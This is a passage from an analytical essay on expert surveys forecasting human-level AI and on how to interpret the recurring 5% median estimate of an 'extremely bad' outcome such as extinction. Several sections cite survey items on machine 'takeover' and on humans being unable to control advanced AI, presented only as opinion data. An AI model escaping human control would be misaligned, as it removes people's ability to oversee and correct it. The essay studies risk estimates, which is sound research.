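| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | A commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
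| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |

(The 2066 date is the median among people who named dates. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.)

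The panel's 2050 looks 11 years earlier than the 2016 date, but it is a median only for futures in which the event happens before 2100. If the panel's medians are treated as one person's forecast, the chance by 2050 is

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40.$$

The panel also gave a 75% chance that the event happens by 2065 if it happens at all, which makes 60% overall. A straight line between the two estimates puts the 50% point in about 2057 or 2058. That is only a few years before the 2016 survey's date, and later than the 2047 that researchers gave for HLMI in the 2023 survey, even though the panel's target is easier. It leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people. Part of the difference may come from the panel's extra condition that more than half of its members must agree the target has been met.

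The panel's short-range forecasts have been too slow in at least one case. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the score could easily have been a little lower, but the experts had allowed five years. This is a reason to suspect that the long-range date of 2050 is also too late, though someone who thinks programming puzzles have little to do with most jobs could accept that the short-range forecast was wrong and still expect 2050.

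Lifland and colleagues give more weight to evidence about AI research itself. They rely mainly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this they calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Simple extrapolations put fully automated AI research between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If these dates are right, the 2016 median for automating AI research was nearly 40 years too late. But the extrapolations start from one uncertain estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

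### What a changed forecast shows

The forecasts made in 2026 have not proved the 2016 dates wrong, because they are opinions rather than results, although they may be better informed than the earlier ones.

When a forecaster uses evidence well, the upward and downward revisions that might come next average out to zero. If $p_0$ is the probability they give now and $p_1$ the probability they will give after the next piece of news, then

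$$p_0 = E(p_1),$$

where $E$ means the average over all the news that might come. Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of taking over AI research by 2030. They think there is a one-in-five chance of news that would raise this to 60%, and a four-in-five chance of news that would lower it to 10%. These average to 20%. If the encouraging news comes, they should switch to 60%, but that does not make the original 20% a mistake.

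Repeated large revisions in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting, because a good forecaster would have anticipated some of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated it, with the experts closest. Only company leaders tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. This suggests that most forecasters do not fully adjust when AI surprises them, so their current dates may still be too late.

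*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the shift toward earlier dates as stronger evidence because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But these methods are not fully independent, because the people who use them have all seen the same AI systems released. If those systems have made AI look closer to human level than it is, all three methods could give dates that are too early.

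Revisions can also reverse quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They do not yet know why the model was wrong. Their new dates may be better, but they could be surprised again.

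Legg's forecast has hardly changed. In a 2011 interview, he gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028. If it does arrive by then, his forecast will have been impressive, but it is only one forecast. Many people have predicted dates for human-level AI, and some of them would be right by luck.

Only outcomes can settle these disagreements, and the end of 2027 will provide a useful one. The 2016 respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of automating AI research at 0% within ten years and 1% within twenty. Suppose that "likely in 2027" means 60%. If AI takes over AI research by the end of that year, the evidence will favor Lifland and colleagues by at least 60 to 1. If it does not, the evidence will favor the 2016 respondents by only

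$$\frac{0.99}{0.40} \approx 2.5.$$

And if governments or companies slow AI down in the meantime, the forecast by Lifland and colleagues won't count either way.

The HLMI date is much harder to refute. The averaged curve from 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so even its arrival in 2029 would not prove the respondents wrong. The first test of whether forecasters can predict somewhat further ahead will come from the 2022 tournament, which has more questions due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

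### Answers that wait for HLMI

Some of the 2016 questions asked what would happen after HLMI arrived. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of HLMI. The middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 25%. The median chance of a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress was higher, at 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. These answers are compatible, since many machines only slightly better than people could still greatly speed up research.

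Survey respondents also judged the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that can do research makes better AI, which does research even faster. Of these respondents, 29% thought the argument was probably right, 50% thought it was probably wrong, and the rest put the chance that it was right at about even.

Nobody can score the forecasts about the years after HLMI until those years have passed. If HLMI arrives in 2061, the two-year forecasts can be scored in 2063 and the thirty-year forecast in 2091. Early accuracy is also a poor guide to these forecasts, because none of the 32 milestones tested whether respondents understood how AI might speed up its own development.

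Even then, the answers may be hard to score. AI Impacts worded its question about technological progress to cover only the period after HLMI, and gave a tenfold increase as an example of a dramatic one. If AI takes over AI research years before it can do every task, as Lifland and colleagues expect, much of the speed-up could come before HLMI. The correct answer might then be "no", even though machines had made technology advance ten times as fast.

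## What the record implies for the catastrophe estimates

In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The respondents' record of forecasting AI's abilities was mediocre. Even a good record would support the 5% estimate only if people who can predict when AI will gain new abilities can also judge how those abilities will affect the world.

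### The question and the answers

Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and asked how good or bad its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. Each person divided 100% among five outcomes. Müller and Bostrom had asked nearly the same question in 2012 and 2013, describing the worst outcome as "existential catastrophe", and the question appeared again in the 2019 survey.

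| Survey | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents (means) | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |
| Müller and Bostrom, highly cited authors (means) | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| 2016 survey (medians) | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2019 survey (medians) | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |

The 2016 medians add up to only 80% because each is the middle answer for one outcome, taken separately. Adding the medians for "bad" and "extremely bad" therefore doesn't give the chance of one or the other happening. Means can be added, and Müller and Bostrom's means for those two outcomes add up to 31%, which they describe as about one in three.

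Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave the worst outcome a mean probability of 18%, while the 5% from Grace's 2016 survey is a median. Means of low probabilities tend to be higher than medians, so the difference is smaller than it looks. In the 2022 round of Grace's survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 14%. The mix of respondents also matters. Müller and Bostrom's large group from the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave the worst outcome 24% on average, compared with 8% among the highly cited authors and 6% in the Greek AI association. The highly cited authors' 8% is close to the mean of 9% that AI researchers gave in 2023.

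Researchers disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe long before anyone asked them to estimate it as a percentage. In a poll in the early 1970s, Donald Michie asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered the question called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

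### What the condition and the "e.g." do

Because respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, the 5% is a conditional probability. To get the chance of a catastrophe from HLMI that arrives by a given date, one has to multiply by the chance that it arrives by then. The averaged forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061, so the chance that it arrives by 2061 and turns out extremely badly is

$$0.50 \times 0.05 = 0.025,$$

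or 2.5%. Some of that harm could come long after 2061, since the question set no deadline. It also left out any disaster that AI might cause before HLMI exists, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon.

The "e.g." makes extinction one example of an extremely bad outcome, and respondents had to decide for themselves what else counted. Some may have included a permanent dictatorship or a war that kills billions. Both fit with the concerns researchers reported in 2023 about the next thirty years. 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share thought so about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

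AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear which outcomes people had in mind, and mentions some evidence that literal extinction was a small part of them. In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, it also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians were 5% or 10%, which Grace and colleagues think might mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined were about that severe. But this wording also covers a future in which everyone is alive and machines are permanently in charge. A headline that experts see a 5% chance of AI killing everyone therefore leaves out the condition and narrows the outcome.

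### Whether knowing the systems helps

Some routes to catastrophe depend on how AI systems are trained and how they fail, which AI researchers know about. The 2016 questionnaire summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with highly advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 39% called this an important problem or one of the most important in the field. People who train AI systems are well placed to judge whether the problem is getting easier to solve.

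A catastrophe would also depend on who builds HLMI, what they use it for, how quickly others copy it and how governments respond. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents may lack expertise in such non-technical matters, and none of the 32 milestones tested that expertise. The closest milestone was explaining a machine's moves, which has some bearing on whether people can supervise AI, but it did not require the explanations to be true.

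Researchers also get regular feedback on their forecasts of AI abilities. Someone who thinks good machine translation is two years away will find out whether they were right, and can adjust. Nobody has had that kind of feedback about technologies that end civilizations. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, and that this creates "deep uncertainty".

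In a more direct test, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the short-range accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so short-range scores don't help anyone choose between a forecaster who says 0.1% and one who says 10%.

Nobody has yet found the link between accuracy and good judgment about risk that the argument needs, though one may exist. The groups' accuracy barely differed, and many of the scored questions had nothing to do with AI, so the test could easily have missed a modest link.

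The tournament's AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 0.38%. The experts had been less wrong about AI progress, which might favor their higher figure, but many of them may have been worried about AI before they made any forecasts. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

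Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. That could apply equally to confident skeptics, whose forecasts also can't be checked until 2100. Few participants on either side changed their minds during four months of discussion, in which they were paid for persuasive arguments.

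Participants who were best at predicting one another's answers gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This is a weak reason to take the lower figures seriously, because predicting opinions is a different skill from predicting events and is easier for people whose own opinions are typical.

### Why the answer stayed at 5%

The median estimate for the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Several versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment gave similar results in 2023.

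| What AI might cause, as asked in 2023 | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The third row should not be higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the answers to these two questions and concludes that the experts weren't thinking carefully. The experts' answers were still more consistent here than on dates, where replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moved the forecast by more than sixty years.

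A stable median can also hide changes in the answers. The median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median for an extremely *good* outcome had already fallen from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022. The median for the bad outcome probably stayed at 5% because that is a convenient round number for "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", much as "ten years" was for moderately hard tasks.

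The 2019 survey is the exception, with a median of 2%. It set a lower standard for HLMI, which might have made HLMI seem less dangerous, so the 2% and 5% figures need not conflict. But the 5% figure has recurred only in one team's surveys, all of which asked for percentages.

### Percentages and odds

The organizers of the 2022 tournament found that the format of the answer can matter far more than the wording of the question (Karger et al., 2023). They asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell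 to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The first of those drops is a factor of

$$0.05 \times 15{,}000{,}000 = 750{,}000,$$

or nearly six orders of magnitude. The follow-up changed two things at once, the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. People asked for a percentage may think of numbers between 1 and 99, and people who have just read about lightning may think of very rare events.

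Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, cites the result as proof that wording can bias answers enormously. Connacher Murphy, who worked on the panel Bouchard criticized, replied that the problem was with measuring low probabilities, not with question wording in general. That is a reasonable defense of the panel's questions about ordinary AI progress, but not of the 5% estimate, because 5% is a low probability.

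The smaller numbers are not more believable, though. A species with a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction every 78 years would last more than a billion years on average, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million. People are more numerous and adaptable than most mammals, but few of the graduates can have meant that humanity is a thousand times safer. The experiment shows that many people have no stable number in mind, but not which format is more accurate.

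Katja Grace answered this criticism in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*. If someone's real estimate were 0.0001% and they felt they had to enter a whole number, they would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all those answers stood for tiny chances. To Grace's knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once. People who had thought a lot about the social impact of very advanced AI presumably had more practice with small probabilities, yet their figures were similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

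The point about whole numbers is right, but it only rules out rounding. A respondent who thinks "very unlikely" and has no figure in mind isn't rounding anything, and may pick 5% because it looks small on a scale of 0 to 100. The last reply is also weaker than it seems, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Grace's stronger argument is that one experiment on the public can't show how AI researchers would respond. Researchers use probabilities at work, so the effect would probably be smaller among them. But an effect a thousandth as large would still be a factor of 750, which would turn 5% into less than 0.01%. Asking researchers in both formats, with and without the examples, would settle much of this.

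### Who chose to answer

People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. Müller and Bostrom made this more likely by saying in their invitation that the results would appear in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The 2016 survey had a more neutral introduction, which described it as a study of "progress in artificial intelligence", according to the AI Impacts printout of the questionnaire.

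The best evidence on selection bias comes from the 2023 survey, in which 15% of the people invited took part. Of those who answered any questions, 95% finished, so the questions about extinction did not drive many people away. In 2022, only 73% finished. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore can't have produced that figure by themselves.

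This check can't detect the opposite problem, of people who stayed away because they found the whole subject silly, as Hubert Dreyfus did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. It would not take very many of them to lower the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%. For half of everyone invited to hold that view, the share among the 85% who did not take part would have to be

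$$\frac{0.50 - 0.15 \times 0.58}{0.85} \approx 0.49.$$

If fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, the median for the whole group would be below 5%. That is only nine percentage points lower than the share among respondents. A median of zero would require a much larger gap, with over half of non-respondents seeing no chance of such an outcome, compared with at most 36% of respondents.

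Some known differences in who answered would have lowered the estimates. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to answer in 2023 and tended to give higher figures for extinction or disempowerment. Women were also less likely to answer, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. AI Impacts is probably right that non-response did not create the concern, but it is much harder to say whether non-response raised the median from 2% or 3% to 5%.

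### Faster progress and greater risk

The 2016 respondents gave AI too little credit on most of the milestones, if the generous count is right. It is tempting to conclude that they must have underestimated the danger as well. But the 5% already assumes HLMI, so it doesn't depend directly on when HLMI arrives. For any date $t$,

$$P(\text{HLMI by } t \text{ and catastrophe}) = P(\text{HLMI by } t) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{HLMI by } t).$$

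Suppose someone gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 5% chance of going extremely badly if it does. The chance that both happen is 2%. If fast progress persuades them that HLMI is 80% likely by 2050, the chance of both doubles to 4%, even though their 5% estimate hasn't changed.

Fast progress could also raise or lower that second number. If HLMI arrives earlier, there is less time to work out how to control it and to pass laws about it. But HLMI that grows out of language models might be easier to instruct than the systems people imagined in 2016, and capable AI could help researchers find and fix dangerous behavior. The surveys show no simple link between when researchers expect HLMI and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Between 2022 and 2023, their date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while their mean estimate of an extremely bad outcome fell.

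The low forecasts that turned out wrong are no reason to raise the 5% estimate either. They were about mathematics, which AI companies were trying hard to automate, whereas nobody is competing to cause a catastrophe and many people are working to prevent one. The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2026 is also no reason to lower the estimate, because it applies only once HLMI exists.

### Three uses of the 5%

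The 5% estimate is too unreliable to determine how much to spend on safety, though some people use it in calculations as if it were a measured probability. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive and a 5% risk, it would save 40 million lives on average. If the risk were 1 in 30 million, as the graduates said when they answered in odds, it would save about 27. The 5% might change that much with the format of the question. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues more generally against using such estimates to decide spending.

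The track record weakens this use further. On tasks much closer to their own work, the same experts' ten-year probabilities scored, at best, about as well as answering 50% every time. There is no reason to expect their catastrophe estimates to be better calibrated. An unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high, so the poor record doesn't show that the true risk is below 5%.

The 5% is much better evidence that AI researchers do not rule out a catastrophe than of how likely one is. It reports their opinions, which holds however well they forecast AI progress on tasks such as laundry or StarCraft. Grace argues that the survey disproves a common assumption that nobody working in AI was worried. In 2023 about 1,000 researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and that count would be the same even if everyone who ignored the invitation had answered zero.

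There is also evidence that researchers take the possibility seriously from a question that didn't ask them to estimate a probability. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% of 327 respondents agreed and 64% disagreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Researchers can take the possibility seriously without sharing the public's fears. In 2023, 55% of the AI researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, and 68% of respondents to the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

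The 5% estimate is also a reason to study the danger more closely, and for that it only has to be too high to dismiss. The track record on dates lends some support to doing so. In 2016, 63% of respondents said that working on Russell's problem then was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. That was easier to defend when HLMI seemed 45 years away and theorem-proving machines seemed nearly as distant. AI has since reached several abilities earlier than respondents expected, which leaves less time for research that has to be finished before HLMI arrives. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority also rose, from about half in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

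The essay against risk estimates points out that governments have to prioritize, and that they don't worry much about an alien invasion. An opinion poll can't show that AI deserves more attention than aliens do. Whether it does depends on specific arguments about how AI could cause a catastrophe, and on whether experiments with real systems support them. Grace similarly advises treating the figures as rough estimates and responding with "urgent more dedicated analysis" rather than acting on the exact numbers.
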